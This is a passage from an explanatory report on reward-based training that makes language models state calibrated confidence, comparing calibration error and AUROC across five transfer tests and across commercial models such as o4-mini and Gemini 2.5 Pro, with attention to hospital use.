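A hospital would want to train a model on questions with known answers and then rely on its confidence on other questions. Five tests give an idea of how well this works. In each, researchers trained a model on one kind of question and tested it on another. The table compares the trained model's stated confidence with that of the untrained model.

| Training and test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
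|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, then medical exam (Bani-Harouni) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| Trivia, then everyday knowledge (Bani-Harouni) | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |
| HotpotQA, then six other sets (Damani) | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, then obscure facts (Wu) | 0.821 | 0.459 | 0.561 | 0.704 |
| Trivia and web searches, then mathematics (Jenane) | 0.322 | 0.333 | 0.538 | 0.669 |

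*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026), the source of the last row, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a Brier reward for confidence alone. The fourth row uses a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

The ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones carried over to every test, with a similar AUROC each time (0.64 to 0.70). Calibration improved greatly in some tests and not at all in others. For a hospital, uneven calibration is less of a problem than uneven ranking would be, because calibration is easier to repair. Still, an AUROC in this range is modest, and reviewers who relied on the confidence scores to find errors would miss many of them.

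Wu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the fourth row, that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. Their model answered only 5.8% of the obscure questions correctly, yet its calibration error of 0.459 means it stated about a 50% chance of being right on average.

Jenane and colleagues got much better calibration on mathematics with a different reward. They sampled several answers to each training question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and used known correct answers to convert that spread into a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability. ECE on the unfamiliar mathematics problems was 0.032, but the AUROC was no better than with the Brier reward. This is one result from one model, and the method, like others based on sampling, will probably miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

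None of the five tests moves from one medical specialty to another, or from exam questions to rare diseases and unfinished cases.

### Whether large developers use these rewards

Academic groups did nearly all this work, training models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The main exception is the study by Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's owner. They trained only a 4-billion-parameter model and do not report using the method in a product.

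In their tests of commercial models from 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate on the 100 hard mathematics problems, at 53% and 54%. But the calibration error of o4-mini's stated confidence was 0.16, while Gemini's was 0.43, close to what it would have been if Gemini had always said it was certain. GPT-5 was also much better calibrated than the models from other companies. These results hint that OpenAI may have rewarded honest confidence during training, but differences in how the models reason could produce the same pattern.
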